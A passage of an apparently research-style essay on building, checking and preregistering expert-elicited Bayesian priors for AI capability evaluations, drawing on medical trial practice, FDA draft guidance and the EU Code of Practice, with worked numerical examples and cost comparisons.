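If the test was sound, one option is to move to a weaker prior. *Elicitation, measuring bias, checking for prior-data conflict and inference* (Evans, Guttman and Li, 2017) builds a prior from experts' bounds and includes ways to check and modify it. With this method, a few bounds can easily produce a strong prior. An expert who is 99% sure that a rate lies between 0.25 and 0.75, and thinks 0.5 most likely, ends up with Beta(12, 12), which carries as much weight as results from 24 tasks. *The Measurement of Statistical Evidence as the Basis for Statistical Reasoning* (2019) describes moving through a series of progressively weaker priors until the conflict disappears. The analyst can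 set up the series without looking at the data, which limits their freedom to choose a convenient replacement.

Another method adds just enough of a vague prior to remove the conflict. *Comparison of Bayesian methods for extrapolation of treatment effects* (2025) includes this method in a simulation study, with the same 5% cut-off. In the running example, 12 successes would require giving the flat prior a weight of only 1.5%, which would raise the estimate from 0.45 to 0.46. This removes the formal conflict, but the panel's prior still dominates the estimate, which is poor protection when the main danger is an underestimate. Fixing the flat prior's weight at 20% beforehand is safer.

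### Sceptical and enthusiastic priors

In medicine, a *sceptical* prior assumes that a large treatment effect is unlikely, and an *enthusiastic* one assumes that the treatment works. *Interpreting Randomized Controlled Trials* explains how researchers use the two priors to decide whether to end a trial early. They stop for success only if the results would convince a sceptic that the treatment works, and for failure only if the results would convince an enthusiast that it doesn't.

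The same idea works for AI, but here the cautious person is the enthusiast, who expects a capable model. A sceptical prior might be Beta(2, 8), with a mean of 0.20, and an enthusiastic one Beta(6, 4), with a mean of 0.60. After 12 successes in 20 tasks, the probability that the model's true success rate exceeds 0.50 is 36% under the sceptical prior and 87% under the enthusiastic one, so the test is too short to settle the matter. After 120 successes in 200 tasks, both probabilities are about 99% or higher.

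The evaluator could then declare the model below the threshold only if the chance that it is above is less than 5% under the enthusiastic prior. In a 20-task test, that means four successes or fewer. Requiring the same certainty under the sceptical prior before adding safeguards would take 18 successes. Given the consequences of the two errors, it would be reasonable to require only the first standard, and to keep temporary safeguards in place while testing continues.

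Sometimes the choice of prior makes little difference. *A Bayesian re-assessment of two Phase II trials of gemcitabine* estimated the probability that a cancer drug's response rate exceeded the level its developers wanted. For patients with no previous chemotherapy, the probability was 0.372 with the main prior, 0.389 with a reference prior and 0.406 with an enthusiastic one, so a reader who saw all three would have no reason to argue about the prior.

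Experts' optimism can matter much more. *The Role of Expert Judgment in Statistical Inference and Evidence-Based Decision-Making* discusses the TOXO trial of pyrimethamine as a preventive treatment. Experts had expected a strong benefit. A later analysis found that using their priors to monitor the trial would have delayed stopping it, which raised the question of whether it is ethical to continue a trial because of such beliefs. A panel that is sure a model is harmless could delay safeguards in the same way.

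### Assuming the worst prior that fits

Every full prior contains details that no expert gave. In the running example, the panel stated a median and a few other values, and the rest came from the Beta curve. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) argue in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that these extra assumptions can be dangerous when a test has few or no failures. Their alternative, *conservative Bayesian inference*, takes only the statements that experts can justify and finds the prior consistent with them that gives the least favourable conclusion.

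Zhao and colleagues apply the method to self-driving cars. In 2013, human drivers in the US had about one fatal event per 92 million miles. By a standard calculation, a car must drive 275 million miles without a fatality before anyone can be 95% confident that it is at least as safe. Zhao and colleagues add one expert statement, the probability that the car has met an engineering goal of being 100 times safer than human drivers. The car then needs 69 million miles if that probability is 90%, and 476 million if it is 10%.

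For a test with no fatalities, the worst prior puts all its probability on two points. It puts the probability of meeting the goal exactly at the goal, and the rest just above the human rate, where an unsafe car is hardest to tell from a safe one.

The same calculation suits a dangerous task that a model may never solve. Suppose experts can justify an 80% chance that the model's success rate is at most 1%, and the evaluator wants to know whether it is at most 5%. The worst prior puts 80% at exactly 1% and 20% just above 5%. After n attempts without a success, the evaluator can be at least this confident that the rate is below 5%:

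(0.8 × 0.99ⁿ) / (0.8 × 0.99ⁿ + 0.2 × 0.95ⁿ)

After 20 attempts, this is 90%, compared with 66% under the flat prior. Reaching 95% takes 38 attempts instead of 58. But if the experts are only 50% sure, it takes 72 attempts, which is worse than with the flat prior.

A single success can reduce the guaranteed confidence to zero. The experts put 80% probability on a rate of at most 1%, but that whole 80% could be at exactly zero, which one success rules out. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, find the same problem in software testing and defend the result because the experts' statements don't exclude the bad case. Experts can avoid the problem by also justifying a minimum rate. If that minimum is 0.1%, one success in 20 attempts leaves a guaranteed confidence of about 17%.

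This caution can greatly increase the amount of testing required. In one of Salako and Muhammad's comparisons, a uniform prior required 4,602 uses of a program without failure. When they kept only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to three ranges, and assumed the worst within each range, the requirement rose to between about 39,000 and 52,000 uses, depending on the ranges and the claim.

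The worst prior also depends on the question. Zhao and colleagues warn that a prior that is conservative about whether a rate is below a limit can be too optimistic about the average rate, so an analyst has to search for the worst prior again for each conclusion in the evaluation.

### Reporting a range of priors

Conservative inference reports only the least favourable answer, while a robust analysis also reports the most favourable one, so a reader can see how much the conclusion depends on the prior. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues take the robust approach in HIP-LLM, a hierarchical model of language model reliability. The analyst gives intervals for the numbers that define the priors, and the software calculates the posterior for many combinations of values from those intervals.

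They illustrate the idea with a coin that lands heads three times in ten tosses. For Beta(a, b) priors with a and b each between 1 and 3, they say the posterior mean ranges from 0.31 to 0.38. Beta(1, 3) actually gives 0.29 and Beta(3, 1) gives 0.43, so the true range is more than twice as wide. They make a similar slip in their advice on representing the beliefs of an expert who expects a success rate between 0.8 and 0.9. They suggest values of a from 8 to 18 and of b from 2 to 4, but this includes Beta(8, 4), whose mean is 0.67.

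Both problems come from varying a and b separately. Varying the mean and the prior weight instead is easier, and experts can understand these quantities more readily. In the running example, an analyst could allow means from 0.20 to 0.40 and weights from 5 to 20 tasks. After 12 successes, the posterior mean would lie between 0.40 and 0.56. After no successes, it would lie between 0.04 and 0.20.

The HIP-LLM experiments tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5 on two coding datasets and two reading datasets. Changing the priors for average performance mainly moved the estimates, while changing the priors for how much related datasets cluster mainly affected the width of the range around those estimates.

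The researchers also simulated a system with a known success rate of 0.586. In the smaller of two simulated tests, with the right weights for each type of task, they got:

| Method | Posterior median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Separate flat priors | 0.578 | 0.549 to 0.606 |
| Priors centred on the true rates | 0.580 | 0.554 to 0.604 |
| HiBayES | 0.575 | 0.546 to 0.601 |
| HIP-LLM | 0.574 to 0.582 | 0.545 to 0.610 |

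The methods hardly differ, but even this "small" test had 1,900 observations, so it provides almost no evidence of how the method would perform with 20. The results for the larger test contain an error, since the HIP-LLM medians lie outside their own 90% intervals in two of the three settings.

A range of priors reflects disagreement, but the evaluator still has to decide how to act on it. For a dangerous capability, the evaluator would normally act on the upper end, so the result depends on how wide a range the analyst chose.

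### Is a safe prior still worth the trouble?

All these defences weaken the panel's influence, so the evaluator may not need a panel at all. A flat prior has the weight of two tasks, so an expert prior capped at ten adds only eight, and mixing it with a flat one weakens it further. Running eight more tasks might be easier than organising a panel. If the evaluation has 200 tasks and most of them give a clear answer, the panel isn't worth organising.

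The panel can still improve a 20-task test a lot. When the true success rate is 0.30, the typical error with the 80/20 mixture is 0.06, and an evaluator using the flat prior would need almost 60 tasks to match that. This is the best case, because the panel's median is exactly right. The defences reduce the damage from a bad panel but don't eliminate it. If the true rate is 0.60, a 20-task test with the mixture is only about as accurate as a nine-task test with a flat prior.

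The reply is stronger when a model solves nothing. After 20 failures, an evaluator can't tell a success rate of zero from one of 2%, and the flat prior contains no information about which is more plausible. Experts may know how close earlier models came to succeeding. In the earlier calculation, one justified expert statement of 80% belief raised the evaluator's confidence from 66% to 90%, even under the worst prior consistent with that statement. But if the experts should have said 50%, the same 20 failures would support only about 70% confidence, and the evaluator would be dangerously overconfident.

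## What should be registered before the test, and what would it cost?

Protecting an evaluation from a wrong prior involves several choices, such as how much weight to give a flat prior. These choices should be registered before the test, along with the panel's distribution, so that nobody can adjust them to suit the results.

### One evaluation from start to finish

For the running example, the work might take seven weeks:

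| Week | What happens | What goes on record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The evaluator draws the 20 test tasks at random and fixes the test conditions | A sealed copy of the tasks, the scoring code, the decision rule and the plan for the panel |
| 2 | The organisers gather evidence for the panel | The dossier, its cut-off date and a list of rejected sources |
| 3–4 | The panel meets | Private judgements, notes of the discussion and the agreed distribution |
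| 4 | The evaluator lodges the prior | A time-stamped file with the prior and the analysis code |
| 5 | The model attempts the tasks | Full logs |
| 6 | The analyst runs the lodged code | The posterior and any departures from the plan |
| 7 | The evaluator scores the panel and publishes | Everything above that is safe to release |

In the sample question put to the experts, two engineers spend three weeks improving the model's prompts and tools. They can do this in weeks 2 to 4, so the panel needn't delay the test. But the engineers will see the model's results on practice tasks, and they should keep these from the panellists unless the plan says everyone will get them as evidence.

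The FDA wants drug companies to set their criteria for including evidence before they search for it. It says they may sometimes do best to decide how much weight to give an old trial before they know its results. An AI evaluator could likewise decide how much to discount the previous release's score before looking it up.

The evaluator can register a prior without revealing it by publishing a *cryptographic hash*, a short code calculated from the file containing the prior. Changing one character of the file gives a completely different code, so once the evaluator releases the file, anyone can check that it is the original. The file should also contain some random text, because otherwise an outsider could hash likely priors until one matched the published code.

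A dishonest evaluator could still publish the hashes of ten different priors and later reveal only the convenient one. A register that numbers every entry for an evaluation would show that the others exist. The time stamp also can't prove that nobody had tested the model by that date, so the evaluator should keep access logs that show when it first ran the model on the tasks.

To score the panel, the evaluator calculates the probability each expert gave to the actual result. Suppose the model solves 12 of the 20 tasks. In their private curves, the three SHELF experts, A, B and C, gave that score probabilities of 0.2%, 1.4% and 8.0%. The agreed prior gave it 1.8% and the flat prior 4.8%, so the evaluator would have done better with the flat prior than with the panel's. One result can't show whether Expert C knew more than the others or always guesses high, but after ten evaluations the evaluator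 would have a better idea.

### When something changes midway

If the developer replaces the model after the evaluator has registered the prior but before the test starts, the panellists can read a description of the change and privately revise their answers. The evaluator then registers a second version and keeps the first, so that readers can see how much the panel's answers changed.

A change during the test is harder to handle, because the early results come from a different system. For example, the model may have solved five of eight tasks when the engineers repair a broken tool. The simplest solution is to report those eight separately and start again from Beta(6, 14) with the 12 unused tasks. The analyst could instead count the old results at half weight, which would give Beta(8.5, 15.5), but only if the registration had already set that discount. The panel could also state a new prior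 that takes the five successes into account, provided the new analysis leaves out those eight tasks. Running the same eight tasks again would be risky, since the engineers have seen where the model failed.

Delays can also make a prior out of date. Jackson and colleagues report that participants in their workshop on AI risk models generally wanted updates in response to events, not just on a schedule. Such events include the release of a much more capable model or a new evaluation result. An evaluator could list them in the registration and ask the panel again if one occurs before the test.

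Each panellist should sign a dated statement that they haven't seen the model's results on the test tasks. If someone on the panel of six turns out to have seen them, the analyst should drop that person's judgement. If the group discussion has already taken place, this isn't enough, because the others may have picked up the information without knowing its source. The analyst can then pool, with equal weights, the distributions that the other five wrote down before the discussion. The registration should also name a fallback prior, such as the flat one, for use if the results reach the whole panel before anyone has answered.

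### What to publish

Health studies often report experts' judgements with little explanation. Soares and colleagues cite a review of health modelling studies up to June 2021, which found 40 structured exercises and 112 that were informal or unclear. The reviewers thought poor reporting made the studies difficult to compare. Soares and colleagues call an exercise structured only if the organisers wrote a protocol beforehand and followed it.

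A full record for an AI evaluation would contain:

| Item | Details |
|---|---|
| Question | Exact wording, test conditions and example tasks |
| Panel | How the organisers chose the experts, and each expert's background and interests |
| Evidence | The dossier, and which sources the organisers left out and why |
| Judgements | Each expert's answers before and after discussion, with reasons |
| Combination | The pooling rule, or notes on how the group reached agreement |
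| Prior | The formula and working code |
| Results | Tasks solved, and the posterior under the main prior and every registered alternative |
| Checks | Any conflict between the prior and the results, and all departures from the plan |

The FDA's list for drug trials includes most of the technical items. The FDA also asks for software versions and the random seeds for each simulation, so that its staff can reproduce the numbers.

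If the model solves 12 tasks, the main result under the 80/20 mixture would be a 48% chance that the true success rate exceeds 0.50. The chance would be 26% under the panel's prior alone and 87% under the enthusiastic prior. From all three figures, a reader can see that the test hasn't settled the question and that even the lowest is above the 20% at which the evaluator had decided to restrict the model.

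Experts may be more honest if nobody can connect them to an unpopular estimate, but readers need names to check for conflicts of interest. The evaluator could publish the experts' names and interests in one list and label the judgements with codes, such as "Expert A". In a panel of six, colleagues may still guess who gave which judgement. Each expert should keep the same code across evaluations to build up a record.

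Some of the evidence may be too dangerous or confidential to publish. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop supported sharing general findings widely and giving detailed scenarios only to trusted technical bodies. A prior for a hacking test would rarely help an attacker, so the evaluator could usually publish it while withholding the tasks and parts of the dossier.

### How many tasks does the prior save?

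An evaluator can also use the prior to plan the length of the test. With a Beta(a, b) prior and n tasks, the posterior variance is

p(1 − p)/(a + b + n + 1)

where p is the posterior mean. Suppose the evaluator expects a rate near 0.30 and wants a posterior standard deviation of 0.05. Then a + b + n + 1 must equal 0.21/0.0025, or 84. The panel's Beta(6, 14) has a + b = 20, which leaves 63 tasks to run. The flat prior has a + b = 2, which leaves 81.

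| Target standard deviation | Tasks needed, flat prior | Tasks needed, panel's prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 18 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 81 | 63 |
| 0.02 | 522 | 504 |

The panel saves 18 tasks in every row, because that is the difference between the two prior weights.

This formula alone is not enough to plan the test. In the first row, the panel's distribution already has a standard deviation of 0.10, so an evaluator who wants no more precision than that could skip the test and report the experts' opinion as a result. The formula also assumes that the panel is right. If the true rate is 0.60 and the model solves 38 of 63 tasks, the estimate under the panel's prior will be 0.53, with a stated standard deviation of about 0.05 but an actual error of 0.07. The registration should set a minimum number of tasks whatever the prior implies, and a higher minimum if the tasks come in families whose results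 tend to be correlated.

### The chance of a conclusive result

Even a precise estimate is inconclusive if it falls on the threshold. *Assurance*, which the FDA calls Bayesian power, is the probability that a planned test will give a conclusive result, averaged over a prior.

Suppose the evaluator will call a result conclusive if the posterior probability that the true rate exceeds 0.50 is below 5% or above 95%, using the flat prior for the analysis. In a 20-task test, that means at most six successes or at least 14. The assurance is then

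Σ m(s), over all conclusive scores s

where m(s) is the probability that the panel's prior gives to s successes. For three test lengths, the chances are:

| Tasks | If the true rate is exactly 0.30 | Averaged over the panel's prior (assurance) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 61% | 60% |
| 40 | 81% | 71% |
| 80 | 98% | 83% |

If the panel's median were the true rate, 80 tasks would almost certainly settle the question. Assurance is lower because the panel thinks the true rate could be close to 0.50, where 80 tasks are often not enough.

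This calculation uses two priors, which the FDA calls the *design prior* (for planning the test) and the *analysis prior* (for analysing the final results). The FDA also recommends trying pessimistic design priors. If the evaluator plans with Beta(10, 10), which centres on the threshold, the assurance of a 20-task test falls to 27%. Anyone who finds that too low would need to add tasks before the test starts.

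Using the panel only for the design prior is much safer than using it in the analysis. If the experts are badly wrong, the test may be too short or longer than necessary, but their mistake can't pull the estimate towards 0.30. But the evaluator loses the 18 tasks' worth of information.

### What a panel costs

Jackson and colleagues call expert elicitation costly and time-consuming, but published accounts usually report how long a panel took rather than what it cost. A Delphi study can take months, while Williams and colleagues held their session with three motor neurone disease specialists in a single day, not counting preparation. They note that each extra question to test calibration takes more of the experts' time.

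If six panellists each spend 12 hours on reading, training and a workshop, and a facilitator and an analyst spend 80 hours between them, the elicitation would take 152 hours. At $150 an hour, the rate METR paid developers in its first trial, that would cost roughly $23,000.

| | Cost of 18 extra tasks | Cost of the panel |
|---|---|---|
| The tasks exist, and each costs $300 to run | $5,400 | $23,000 |
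| A specialist must also spend 20 hours writing each task | $59,400 | $23,000 |

If the evaluator already has a large pool of tasks, running 18 more is cheaper than convening a panel unless each task costs more than about $1,300. Capping the panel's prior at a weight of ten cuts the saving from 18 tasks to eight and raises the break-even price to about $2,900 per task. Panels look better when the evaluator has run out of tasks, since good private ones are slow to write. But the evaluator could reuse new tasks on the next model, whereas the panel would have to meet again.

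One workshop can cover several task families or models, which spreads the cost of recruiting and training the experts. It still takes specialists away from other work, and some evaluators may find it easier to get funding for computing than to find six experts who are free in the same week.

### Precedents in medicine

Medical researchers have used experts' probability distributions to plan trials. In an example from Soares and colleagues, researchers asked experts how likely patients with bronchiolitis, a lung infection, were to need hospital admission under two treatments. The researchers held online workshops using the IDEA protocol, gave the facilitator a standard script, and averaged the experts' final answers with equal weights. The result helped set the size of the trial.

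Williams and colleagues' panel had the same purpose. To check the answers, the researchers turned the experts' medians into an example group of 100 patients with their test results. An AI evaluator could similarly show a panel a simulated scorecard. Two of the three experts had helped write the grant application for the trial. That is understandable in a small field, but they had an interest in the new test doing well, and an AI panel should avoid experts with a similar interest in the result.

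Both cases are precedents for consulting experts before a study begins. Trials that publicly registered an elicited prior and then used it for their main result are harder to find. The FDA's best-known example of an informative prior comes from the trial of Rebyota, a treatment for recurrent *C. difficile* infection that the agency approved in 2022. That prior used data from an earlier trial of the same product.

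The FDA announced its draft guidance on Bayesian trials on 12 January 2026 and took comments until 13 March. It doesn't appear to have issued a final version by early December, and even a final version wouldn't be binding. *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (2026) turns the draft into a checklist for planning documents, and an AI evaluator could adapt that checklist.

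Drug companies that follow the FDA's draft would specify and justify the whole prior in the trial protocol, report how much it influences the result, and plan analyses with reasonable alternatives. All of this suits AI evaluations well. But the draft has only a short paragraph on expert elicitation, as a possible way to decide how heavily to rely on earlier data. The FDA wants companies to discuss the elicitation with the agency before running it and to specify the method in advance. So the draft strongly supports registering a prior but gives much weaker support for getting one from a panel.

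The advice to talk first is worth following. If a government body will decide whether to restrict a model, it should see the plan for the panel while it can still object to the choice of experts or the wording of the question. If it objected to the prior only after the test, it would seem to be objecting to the result.

### The EU's Code of Practice

Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. The code's rules on severe risks are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Developers who sign up define risk tiers, mainly by what a model can do. They must then estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier their existing models have reached.

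Developers can give these estimates as date ranges or probability distributions, and can draw on surveys and combined forecasts. They must explain their assumptions and uncertainties. They must also give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy of the framework containing the estimates within five business days of confirming the framework, which creates a dated record outside the company.

This kind of forecast concerns the date when some future model will cross a threshold, so it isn't a capability prior. It also comes from the developer, which has conflicts of interest. An independent panel could still use the forecast as evidence and later compare it with what happened.

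Signatories must also gather information that doesn't depend on testing the particular model, and use it when they design their evaluations. The eight suggested methods include "expert interviews and/or panels" and forecasts of general trends, so a developer can comply without convening a panel. These provisions don't require a Bayesian prior. The code does require "state-of-the-art" evaluations and risk estimates, but Jackson and colleagues point out that it doesn't define the term for risk modelling, and that experts haven't agreed on a definition.

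The code gives evaluators a better reason to track how accurate their predictions are. It requires developers, when deciding whether a risk is acceptable, to include a safety margin that accounts for, among other things, the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". Nobody can calculate that accuracy unless someone recorded the earlier predictions before the results came in.
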